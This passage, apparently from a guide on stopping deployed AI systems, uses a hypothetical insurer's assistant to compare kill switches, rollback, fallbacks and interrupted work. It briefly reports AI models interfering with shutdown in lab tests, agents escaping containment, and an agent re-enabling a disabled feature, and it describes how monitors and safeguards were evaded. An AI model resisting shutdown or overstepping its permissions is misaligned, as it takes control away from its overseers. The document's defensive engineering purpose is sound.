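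Removing the AI servers from the load balancer altogether stops new requests from reaching them, but requests in progress may continue. According to AWS's *Edit target group attributes for your Application Load Balancer*, the load balancer waits 300 seconds by default for unfinished requests. This process, called draining, suits routine maintenance, when the old version is harmless and nobody wants to cut customers off. In an emergency, it can give a long agent task another five minutes to run.

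The operator can shorten the wait. AWS's *Optimize load balancer connection draining parameters for Amazon ECS* suggests five seconds for services that answer in under a second, but warns against this for long requests, such as streaming connections. A chat assistant that streams its replies falls into the second group. The insurer could keep the long wait for routine updates and write a shorter one into its emergency procedure, accepting that some customers will see a reply break off.

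Operators need to take more care with AWS's Network Load Balancer, which handles connections instead of individual requests. *Edit target group attributes for your Network Load Balancer* notes that a server being removed may still receive new connections while the change spreads. To ensure that existing connections close, the operator has to turn on connection termination or take another step that AWS lists.

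Making the AI servers fail their health checks so that the load balancer avoids them can backfire. When too few servers are healthy, AWS's Application Load Balancer sends traffic to all of them, on the theory that a server that may be faulty is better than none. This policy, known as failing open, is reasonable for a shop. But if the insurer marked every AI server unhealthy to suspend the system, the load balancer could start sending traffic to all of them again.

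### Switches that change an address

Other traffic switches act further from the system, by changing a record in the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS translates a name, such as the insurer's web address, into the numerical address of a machine. AWS's on/off routing controls work this way. Operating one changes the record, so new visitors go to a different machine, such as one that serves only the fallback.

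The address change takes time to spread, because computers along the way keep a copy of the old address. Each record has a lifetime, after which they should look up the address again. AWS's *Best practices for routing control in ARC* calls 60 or 120 seconds a common choice for records that may have to change in an emergency. A browser that is already connected does not look up the address again, and can keep sending requests to the old system until it reconnects. AWS's Application Load Balancer lets a connection stay open for an hour by default. A customer who connected just before a two-minute record expired could keep reaching the assistant for about 62 minutes after the stop. With the 300-second connection limit that AWS gives as an example, that falls to about seven minutes.

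Even these figures hold only if every machine respects the record's lifetime. *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found some resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, replacing that lifetime with their own. AWS's *DNS caching* also warns that Java virtual machines, which run Java programs, are notorious for keeping addresses indefinitely unless configured otherwise. If the insurer's queue worker is a Java program and the address changes at five in the afternoon, the worker might keep using the old address overnight or indefinitely.

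An address switch is a poor way to stop harmful output quickly. It is better for moving customers away from a whole region, and it can serve as a backup when the gateway is unreachable.

AWS also advises operators to change routing controls through the API instead of the web console, and to keep emergency credentials in a physical safe or a virtual vault. These precautions seem reasonable given that customers could not log in to their flag service in October 2025.

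### Keys, servers and the supplier

If the switches in the application and the network fail, the insurer can delete its API key, the secret string that identifies its account in every call to the supplier. This should stop every program that uses the key, including any that nobody remembered.

Deletion can take a while to take effect, though. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (2026), Leon, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes creating a Google API key, deleting it, and sending three to five requests a second until Google stopped accepting them. Leon repeated this ten times over two days. The deleted keys kept working for almost 8 to nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The success rate also fell erratically. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

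Other kinds of credential stopped working much sooner. Google's newer keys for its Gemini models took about a minute, and its service-account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, took about five seconds. Google first declined to change anything, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delays may now be shorter. The delay depends on the type of credential, and the insurer can measure it in advance with a spare key. An operator who deletes an old-style key and sees it vanish from the screen may wrongly conclude that the assistant has stopped.

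Tools often use tokens, which are temporary passes that a login service issues. Cancelling a login may not cancel its tokens, because the receiving service checks a token's signature and expiry date without going back to the issuer, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). In Microsoft's system such a token lasts an hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Where both sides support continuous checks, a token can last up to 28 hours, but events such as an administrator's revocation can end it early.

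Microsoft also lets companies give each AI agent its own identity. Its *Disable agent identities* describes how an administrator can stop a single agent from obtaining tokens, or block whole categories of agents across the organisation. If the insurer's letter tool worked under such an identity, disabling that identity would stop the tool from obtaining new tokens. Any token it already held would presumably keep working until it expired, which could be long enough to send many letters, so the letter software should also check its own flag.

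A company that hosts its own model can stop the servers that run it. Cloud platforms usually send a program a stop signal first so it can finish its work, then force it to close if it does not. If the platform automatically keeps a set number of servers running, it will replace any that an operator shuts down by hand, so the operator has to set that number to zero instead.

For a rented model, the equivalent is for the supplier to refuse the insurer's API calls. This is the only listed control that stops the second team's tool even if the insurer doesn't know the tool exists, provided the team's key belongs to the same account. It takes effect only after someone at the insurer reaches someone at the supplier with the authority to act, which could take hours on a Sunday night. If the insurer's gateway switches to a second supplier whenever the first one fails, the cut-off only moves the work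 to that second supplier.

The table compares the controls as they would apply to the insurer. The speeds for gateway rules and server shutdown are estimates.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Rough speed | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag in the web application | Chat | Night queue, waiting letters, second team | Up to 30 seconds | Engineers on call |
| Gateway rule | Chat and night queue | Second team, waiting letters | Seconds to a few minutes | The team that runs the gateway |
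| Load balancer | New requests from the website | Night queue, second team | Seconds for new requests, up to five minutes for those in progress | The network team |
| Address record | New connections from customers | Open connections, programs that keep old addresses | One or two minutes for most new visitors, over an hour for some | The network team |
| Deleting the model key | Every call with that key | Calls with other keys, waiting letters | Five seconds to 23 minutes, judging by Google's credentials | Whoever administers the supplier account |
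| Disabling the letter tool's login | New letters from any source | Letters already handed over for posting | Up to an hour if the tool holds a token | The security team |
| Stopping model servers | Everything that runs on them | Copies of the model elsewhere | Seconds to minutes | Whoever hosts the model, here the supplier |
| Supplier refuses calls | Every call from the account | Other accounts and suppliers, waiting letters | Fast once somebody decides | The supplier |

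The last column matters as much as the speeds. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions for anyone ordering a shutdown, including who owns the mechanism, how to contact them and how to verify that it worked. The insurer's on-call engineer may control only the mechanism in the first row. If so, the insurer needs names and telephone numbers for the owners of all the others before an incident.

### Out of the AI's reach

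A flag check inside the assistant's own program works only if the program reaches it. An agent stuck in a long tool call, or a server too overloaded to respond, will not read a new flag value however quickly it arrives. A block in the gateway or on the letter tool's login does not depend on the assistant's program.

The other reason for keeping the switch outside is that many agents now have permission to edit files, run commands and change settings. Suppose the insurer asks an agent to clear errors from the company's logs, and the agent finds that a disabled feature is causing them. The agent could complete the task efficiently by turning the feature back on. In laboratory tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

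The account the assistant runs under should not have permission to change flags, gateway rules or login settings, start new servers, or create keys. The assistant's letter tool should be a separate program that holds its own credential and does its own check. An auditor can verify most of this by reading a list of permissions, which is much easier than showing that a model with broader permissions would never use them.

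OpenAI also detects trouble from outside the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A separate AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so the default is to stop. But these agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic.

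Flags would not have stopped that break-in. Casalboni (2026), whose employer, Unleash, sells a feature-flag system, concedes this in *The AI Kill Switch you actually need*. The agents had left the environment meant to contain them, so a setting in one application would have made no difference. Casalboni argues that flags are for more common trouble, such as an agent issuing unintended refunds. That seems right, and it describes the insurer's likely emergencies quite well.

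Feldgoise and colleagues expect that operators may need several of the broader controls at once to stop an escaped agent, with more coordination between the controls' owners. An agent that runs on a rented model depends on the supplier to compute its every step. If the insurer's supplier cut off the account, the agent would stop, wherever its program was running, unless it had obtained another key. An agent that had copied an openly available model onto someone else's machines would not depend on a supplier, and only the owner of those machines or their network could stop it.

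### How many agents have a documented stop

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, including chat assistants, agents that operate a web browser and platforms on which businesses build their own. They found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30. They found none for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, even though all four act autonomously. The paper does not put the other six in either group.

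These numbers measure documentation. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test whether any stop worked. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Some agents may well have stops that aren't documented, and the documented stops may fail. The products may also have changed in the almost one year since.

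The index also mostly covers controls for individual users, not operators. A pause button in a chat window lets one user stop one task, but an operator needs to stop the agent for everybody, including tasks that nobody is watching. On several of the business platforms, events such as a new email can start an agent with no person involved, so there is no user to press pause. For 12 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when a user reached a limit, which would make it hard for an operator to confirm that a stop had worked.

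On some of the business platforms, the only choices are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If the insurer had built its claims assistant on such a platform, alongside agents for payroll and customer complaints, it might have to shut down all three to stop one letter tool.

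## How narrowly can a stop be aimed?

To turn off only the letter tool, the insurer's software must recognise a letter when it decides whether to let work through. An operator can aim a stop at a user, an account, a region, a function, a tool, a model version or the whole service, but only by using attributes that the system already records and checks on each request.

The flag check in the earlier pseudocode compares only the task, so it can turn off chat everywhere but not in just one region. To stop chat in one region, the application would also have to pass the region to the check, and staff would need a rule that names both the task and the region.

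How narrowly a stop can be aimed also depends on where the check runs. The web application records which customer has logged in, while the gateway receives only a call with the application's key and a model name. An operator at the gateway can therefore stop one model version for everybody, but cannot stop one customer's calls unless the application attaches a customer number to every call. The night queue has no logged-in customer, so its worker program would have to take the number from the claims file.

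Some requests will still lack the attribute, and the rule's wording determines whether they are blocked. "Refuse if the region is north" lets through a job with no region, while "Accept only if the region is south or east" blocks it. An engineer writing the rule in the middle of the night should already know which of these mistakes the insurer prefers.

Even a recorded attribute may differ from the one an order refers to. The insurer's "region" is where its servers are, but a national regulator cares where the customers are, and on a busy day servers in the south may answer a customer in the north.

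GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a fairly narrow switch in ordinary use. When GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, administrators at companies on its business plans got a setting for that one model, off by default. Users could reach the model from ten places, including several code editors, the command line and a phone app. This switch works because GitHub's servers can tell which organisation a user belongs to and which model they have picked. Three days after adding the model, GitHub had to turn it off for everybody.

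### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government that took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it suspended both models for all users.

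Anthropic's other models kept running because each request names the model it is for, which let Anthropic separate the two banned models from the rest. Anthropic had no comparable way to separate the people.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Identity checks would not have quickly solved this either. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Business customers were even harder to screen, because one company's key may serve hundreds of employees. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that access can also run through internal tools and autonomous agents.

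The stop went further than the order, which was itself much broader than the danger the government had described. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that the letter suspended exports to destinations worldwide and to all foreign nationals, but that the risk Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named was use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

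Anthropic also had to stop the model on systems it did not run. According to a copy of its status page in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), Anthropic posted the suspension notice at 8:50 pm Eastern, three and a half hours after the directive arrived. AWS, which resells the models through its Bedrock service, posted its own notice 36 minutes later. The copy of that notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) says Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, which suggests Anthropic could not do it alone. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day. The next morning Netlify, a web-hosting company, reported that requests to the model through its gateway were failing.

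Access returned in stages, starting with Mythos 5 on 26 June. A second letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. This made the order much easier to carry out, because Anthropic now needed to know only which organisation an account belonged to, not each user's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, so Anthropic would have needed a way to add or remove an organisation quickly.

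The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to follow. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a tester got an answer that same day through an AWS route serving US regions, while a global route returned errors and a third route reported that the model did not exist. The tester could not establish why and had not tried the third route before the suspension, so this is weak evidence that each route can be switched off separately. It does show that the result of one request, whether an answer or a refusal after a stop, is little evidence of how other routes will respond.

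Secondary accounts can get a stop's dates wrong. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) understates the length of an 18-day order. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) is more misleading, because it marks the failure as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned. Netlify may have closed the notice because it could do nothing more. The company that carried out a stop is a better source for its dates.

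The narrowest measure, and the last to arrive, was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the directive, and during the suspension Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise that technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It screens requests by their content, regardless of the user's nationality. But it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and some users complained within days of the model's return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

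### Which orders could the insurer carry out?

Anthropic found out on a Friday evening that it could not carry out an order as written. An operator can find out earlier by listing the orders it might plausibly receive and checking each one against the system. For the insurer, the list might start like this:

| Possible order | Attribute to check | Does the system have it? | What has to stop today |
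| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send no more letters | Tool | Yes, if the letter software has its own flag | Letters |
| Stop using one model version | Model name | Yes, at the gateway | That version, plus any tool that bypasses the gateway |
| Stop serving customers who live in one country | Home address | In the policy file, but no check reads it | The whole assistant |
| Stop answering questions about water damage | Subject of the question | Only when the customer has opened a claim | All chat |
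| Stop serving anyone under 18 | Age of the person typing | Only the policyholder's date of birth | The whole assistant |
| Stop serving foreign nationals | Citizenship | No | The whole assistant |

The third row is easy to fix, because the insurer already holds the address and engineers can add it to the check in an afternoon. The second row needs more care. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to review model aliases, routing logic and fallback behaviour for anything that still points to a suspended model. An alias is a name such as "latest" that the supplier can point to a new version. If the insurer's rule blocks the version by its full name and the fraud team's tool requests "latest", the rule may not match.

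The insurer could fix the problem in the last row by recording every customer's citizenship, but it probably shouldn't, because that is a lot of intrusion to prepare for one unlikely order. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a comment from another law firm, Steptoe, foresees global firms having to sort staff by citizenship instead of role. Gizmodo describes the outcry when users learned that Claude might ask some of them for a government ID, which Anthropic said was unrelated to the order. It is reasonable to decide in advance that some orders will cut off everyone, provided that a fallback is ready.

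Anthropic's 26 June arrangement suggests that an operator could also use its list of checkable attributes to offer the authority a scope that works on the first evening. Without a list, the operator has nothing specific to offer. The authority might still refuse, and in June it took two weeks to settle on organisations as the dividing line.

Patterns of behaviour are harder to target than anything in the table. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a risky pattern of use, which may not be visible in any single request. Zheng (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that customers cannot opt out of data retention for Fable 5 because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. An operator that deletes everything immediately protects its users' privacy but cannot aim a stop at such patterns.

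### Narrow first or broad first?

Feldgoise and colleagues classify kill switches as surgical or blunt, and find both kinds at every level. Someone who controls a network can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. A data centre's owner can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broader actions may cause more disruption to people who have nothing to do with the incident, so Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to ask for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt the incident.

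That is sound advice once somebody knows where the harm is coming from. In the first minutes of an incident, often nobody does.

Suppose the outdated policy wording in the insurer's search index, from the earlier example, spoils only the answers about water damage. Those are 5% of the questions, or 2 of the 40 requests a second at peak. The engineers need 20 minutes to write and check a rule that blocks only those requests. If they leave the assistant running in the meantime, about 2,400 requests get a wrong answer. If they turn everything off first, no requests get a wrong answer, but 45,600 unaffected requests go to the fallback.

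Stopping everything first is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as sending a customer to the fallback. The break-even ratio is (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the share of requests that cause harm, so it doesn't depend on the 20 minutes it takes to write the rule. A wrong answer about cover could cost a customer thousands of pounds, while the fallback might mean ten minutes on hold, so the insurer should probably stop everything first. A bank whose fraud screening has no good fallback could reach the opposite answer with the same formula.

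Narrow rules also miss some requests they should stop. If the water-damage rule catches only 90% of the bad requests, 720 an hour still get through at peak. Keeping the whole assistant off to stop those 720 would also divert 136,800 harmless requests an hour, or 190 for each wrong answer avoided. Accepting the imperfect rule may well be right, but only if the insurer has measured what it misses.

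A narrow stop is harder to check than a full stop. After a full stop, any call to the model is a failure, and an engineer can see it on a graph. A narrow stop leaves most of the traffic running, so somebody has to search it for requests that should have been blocked.

The usual compromise is to stop broadly and then narrow the stop. In the *Deployment Corrections* scenario, the company that restored its old cap on prompts spends several months identifying and restricting the culprits before it lifts the cap. Anthropic's suspension followed the same course in 18 days. A broad stop meant for an evening can last for weeks if nobody has begun work on the narrow one.

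### Copies on other people's machines

All these scopes assume that each request passes through a machine the operator controls. Suppose the insurer also gives its loss adjusters, who inspect damaged houses, a tablet app containing a small model that drafts notes without a phone signal. No gateway receives those requests. The app can check a stop flag whenever it connects, and the developers can make it refuse to run if it has not connected for a set time. With a limit of 24 hours, a stop takes effect on every tablet within a day, but an adjuster who works for two days without a signal cannot use the app on the second day.

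A supplier can use the same time limit for software that runs on a customer's own servers. The stop then depends on the customer leaving the check in place, because an administrator with full control of a machine can usually remove the check.

Open-weight models are the extreme case, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can run a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that one of its hosted models was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Safeguards shipped with open weights cannot replace a stop, because users can easily disable them, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to do so.

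Some partial measures remain. Hosting platforms can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though determined ones can find the model elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It can also ask cloud companies to stop serving the model, much as Anthropic asked AWS, and this could matter a lot if most users reach the model through a few such companies.

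Finding the copies is also difficult. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that link a modified model to its source, but both are harder to maintain once the weights are public. Developers can also watch publicly hosted variants, look for patterns of abuse on their own comparable hosted systems, and share warnings with each other. These methods can help developers anticipate the kind of misuse to expect, but they don't stop a copy.

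If the insurer ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it could use every switch from the flag to the power supply, and an order like June's, addressed to the developer, would not have interrupted its service. But the insurer would lose the supplier's cut-off, the only control that could stop the fraud team's forgotten tool.

If whoever runs a copy refuses to stop it, the remaining controls are in the hardware and the network. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes several for data centres, such as kill switches on chips, limits on the connections between chips and ways to classify workloads. These could be used against a large copy that serves many people, but they might disrupt whatever else runs in the building. The paper proposes selecting data centres for monitoring by their computing capacity, so a copy on a single office server would probably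 not be covered.

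## What takes over once the system is stopped?

When the insurer's staff turn off the claims assistant, customers keep sending up to 40 questions a second. An earlier version of the assistant, a simpler program, another company's model or a claims handler could answer them, or the insurer could put up a notice saying that the assistant is unavailable. Staff also have to decide what to do with the replies, jobs and letters that were half done when the assistant stopped.

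Rollback is the most attractive choice because customers keep the whole service and may not notice anything, but it is also the hardest to do properly.

### What a rollback has to restore

An assistant's behaviour comes from its code, model, instructions, documents, tools and settings together. To bring back last Tuesday's behaviour, the insurer needs a record of which version of each part was running last Tuesday, and a stored copy of every part it controls. The record could be as short as this:

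```
release 118, in service from 24 November
  application code    build 812
  model               full version name and date, never "latest"
  instructions        version 41
  document index      snapshot of 23 November, made with indexing model 3
  tools               claim lookup, letters
  guardrail           rules version 9
```

If each of these six parts has an old and a new version, there are 64 possible combinations, and the insurer's customers have probably used only two of them. An engineer who restores the old instructions but leaves the new model running creates a third combination, which may work well but which nobody has tried.

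A partial rollback makes sense when somebody knows the cause. For the outdated policy wording, restoring the document index is enough. When the cause is unclear, restoring the whole set is safer.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear.

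Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. OpenAI says the change was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gives no figures. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The order of these steps, new instructions first and then a rollback, is worth copying. New instructions can reach the servers quickly, but they don't change the model's training, so they can only suppress the bad behaviour. The rollback removed it a day later. OpenAI needed that day even though it had the old version and controlled the whole deployment. An insurer that has never timed its own rollback shouldn't promise anyone that it takes minutes.

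OpenAI also had good reason to restore the whole previous version. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic, so removing only one change on Sunday night might not have helped. The rollback did not require knowing the cause, and OpenAI was still testing fixes when it announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

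### What gets in the way

The insurer rents its model, and the supplier may have retired the version in the insurer's record. The insurer could then restore only its own parts around a newer model, which would be another untried combination. To avoid this, the insurer can ask the supplier for retirement dates and choose a new version to roll back to before the old one is retired. A legal article on Mondaq, written after the US government's order cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, suggests using older models where they are good enough, because governments are less likely to have them turned off. That is reasonable, but older models are also closer to retirement.

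Changed data formats can also block a rollback. For example, the old assistant may be unable to read notes on claims that the new one saved in a new format. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Google's own account by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a similar mismatch in March 2022. Engineers removed a field from a database after taking every use of it out of the code, but one part of the payments system received updates slowly, and its live version still needed the field. Customers could not complete payments, and the outage forced the postponement of a Pokémon GO event.

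A rollback deliberately creates the mismatch that Google's engineers created by accident, because it runs old code on new data. The insurer should therefore keep old fields until it no longer plans to return to any version that reads them. If it restores an old document index, it also has to restore the indexing model that built it. The retriever finds passages by comparing numbers that an indexing model computes from the text, and numbers from different indexing models are generally not comparable.

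Stored user memory is easier to overlook. ChatGPT can keep notes about a user between conversations, and OpenAI saw cases where this memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that slow leaks are covered and saves a note saying so. After the rollback, the old version reads the note and may repeat the mistake. If every note records which release wrote it, staff can hide the ones written by the faulty release.

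A company that runs its own model also needs computing capacity for the old version. Suppose the insurer received 40 requests a second and had 20 servers that could each handle 2, plus 4 more with the old version already loaded. Those 4 could handle only 8 requests a second. If the insurer sent them all 40, they would fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains how one overloaded server can take down the rest, as its load moves to the remaining servers and overloads them too.

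The engineers would have to move 8 requests a second, reload the old version onto the 4 servers this frees, and repeat. If each reload takes 15 minutes, the rollback takes an hour, and 72,000 of that hour's 144,000 requests still reach the faulty version. It would be better to send those 72,000 to another fallback in the meantime.

### Rules, other models and people

The simplest replacement is ordinary software. tianpan.co suggests falling back from AI search to keyword search, or from a conversation to a fixed page of answers, so that users still have a less capable version of the feature. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* gives the example of Google Search, which favours higher-ranked web pages under heavy load, though this may make the results less accurate, and recomputes them once the load falls. The insurer could build a claim status page that looks up a claim and shows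 one of a dozen prewritten sentences, none of which discusses the terms of a policy, so the page cannot misstate them.

Another company's model can do far more than a status page, but it may have the same fault. If the insurer's document index contains the wrong policy wording, a second model that reads from the index will quote the same wrong terms, and so will claims handlers who look up policies there. Before choosing a fallback, the insurer should list the parts each option shares with the assistant.

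A second supplier protects against losing the first. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer's access, without liability for the customer's losses, if the law prohibits the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. They are also the least likely to have a second model tested and ready.

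For some customers only a person will do, and the insurer can work out how many people it needs. Suppose a conversation with the assistant averages ten questions. At peak, 40 questions a second then make 14,400 conversations an hour. If a claims handler can deal with ten customers an hour, replacing the assistant entirely would take 1,440 handlers. No insurer keeps that many in reserve, so most customers have to go elsewhere:

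| What the customer wants | Share (invented) | Conversations an hour | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To know where a claim stands | 60% | 8,640 | Claim status page |
| To know what a policy says | 30% | 4,320 | The policy itself and a page of common questions |
| To report a new claim or dispute a decision | 10% | 1,440 | A claims handler |

The calls in the last row alone would keep 144 handlers busy every minute. If only 100 are on shift, they serve 1,000 customers an hour and the queue grows by 440. After three hours 1,320 people are waiting, and anyone who joins then waits 79 minutes, assuming nobody hangs up. An online form for new claims might halve the calls to 720 an hour, which 72 handlers could manage, but the insurer would need to build it before the emergency.

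The earlier argument for stopping everything first, rather than only the water-damage answers, was based on a hold time of about ten minutes. If a full stop pushes the wait to 79 minutes, the insurer has more reason to narrow the stop quickly.

The length of a suspension matters as well as the volume of work. Suppose the night queue summarises 3,000 claims files, and each summary saves a handler 20 minutes of reading. Each night the queue stays off then adds 1,000 hours of reading, or 125 working days. In Mondaq's example, an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to take on new clients might tolerate losing it for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. A fallback plan should therefore state how long the fallback can last and what happens after that.

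The last option is a notice that the assistant is unavailable. It should give a telephone number for emergencies such as a burst pipe and say that the insurer will extend any deadlines that customers miss because of the stop. A notice is hard to break and does not mislead customers, so it is probably better than a second model that nobody has tested on insurance questions.

### Is the old path "tested by definition"?

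Companies that sell feature flags tend to treat the fallback as the easy part. In *Financial service institutions*, a post on Unleash's blog, Ferranti (2026) says that the state a kill switch returns to "has already been tested by definition", because it was running before the new agent. Ferranti's example is a lender that replaces its loan approval rules with an AI agent. If the agent approves loans that break the lender's criteria, the switch restores the rules the lender had used for several years.

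A week after the agent's launch, Ferranti is mostly right. The rules are the same, the volumes are similar, and the staff remember how everything works. Several years of real loans are also better evidence than any laboratory test. But they only show that the rules worked with the staff, data and number of applications of the time, and all of these can change. If the insurer had 400 claims handlers before it launched the assistant and has 100 now, its old telephone service would fail today, even though it worked before. Code that nobody runs also tends to stop working.

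AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes a close counterexample, an outage at Amazon around 2001. Amazon's website had begun showing shipping speeds for every product, and its web servers looked up those speeds in a database. The database could not keep up, so engineers gave each server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If a cache failed, its server would go back to querying the database directly.

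This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, and every server queried the database at once. The whole website went down, along with Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database. The fallback was the old path, which engineers had replaced because it could not carry the load.

AWS concludes that its engineers should almost never use fallbacks, and prefers to make the main system more reliable or return an error for the calling program to handle. That advice suits breakdowns, when the operator still wants the main system. An operator who suspends an AI system has decided that it is harmful, so making it more available would not help. The insurer therefore does need a fallback, and AWS advises running any such fallback in production as often as possible. A tianpan.co (2026) post similarly suggests sending an AI feature's fallback some real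 traffic every day, so that a fault shows up while few users depend on it.

### Work that was half done

The number of tasks in progress equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long each takes. If a reply takes eight seconds to write, a stop at peak interrupts about 320 replies. One might read "Yes, your policy covers water damage" and break off before "unless the leak was gradual", which leaves the customer worse off than the whole answer or no answer would. The application should delete partial replies and show the notice in their place.

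Stopping the system partway through a task with several steps can do more damage. Suppose the insurer also lets the assistant move customers to a new policy by cancelling the old one, issuing the new one and taking a payment. A stop between cancelling and issuing leaves a home uninsured, although it would have been covered if the task had never started or had finished. If one of these tasks starts every five seconds, and ten seconds pass between cancelling and issuing, a stop leaves two customers without cover on average. They would probably not find out until they made a claim.

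The easiest remedy is to reorder the steps. If the assistant issues the new policy before it cancels the old one, a stop in between leaves the customer with two policies for a while, which does little harm. Engineers can check every point between two steps by asking what the customer would be left with if the task ended there.

For work already under way, staff can finish it, cancel it or reverse it:

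| Work in progress | Finish | Cancel | Reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-written reply | Only if the answers themselves are not the problem | Usually best, with the partial text deleted | Tell the customer to disregard it |
| Queued claims summaries | Only if the summaries are sound | Hold the jobs and run them later | Warn any handler who has used a faulty summary |
| Letter waiting to go out | After a person has read it | Hold it, because it may contain a real deadline | If it has gone, send a correction |
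| Policy change with some steps done | Best once the old policy is gone | Safe only before the first step | Reinstate the old policy and refund the payment |

Once the model is off, only ordinary software or a person can finish a policy change, and either needs a log of which steps are complete. The insurer also needs the log to reverse a change, because otherwise it might refund a payment that never went through. The log matters at restart too, because a system that reruns interrupted tasks from the beginning will charge some customers twice unless each payment has its own number and the payment software rejects repeated numbers.

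### When stopping is the dangerous part

For the insurer's assistant, being off is usually safe as long as the fallback works, but the same is not true of a driverless car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that their choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

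Cars stayed where they were while they waited for answers. Fortune (2025) describes some stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and a company spokesperson said just over 800 of its cars had entered it. Some accounts give this as 1,500 stalled cars, which is probably wrong, since one car could stop several times.

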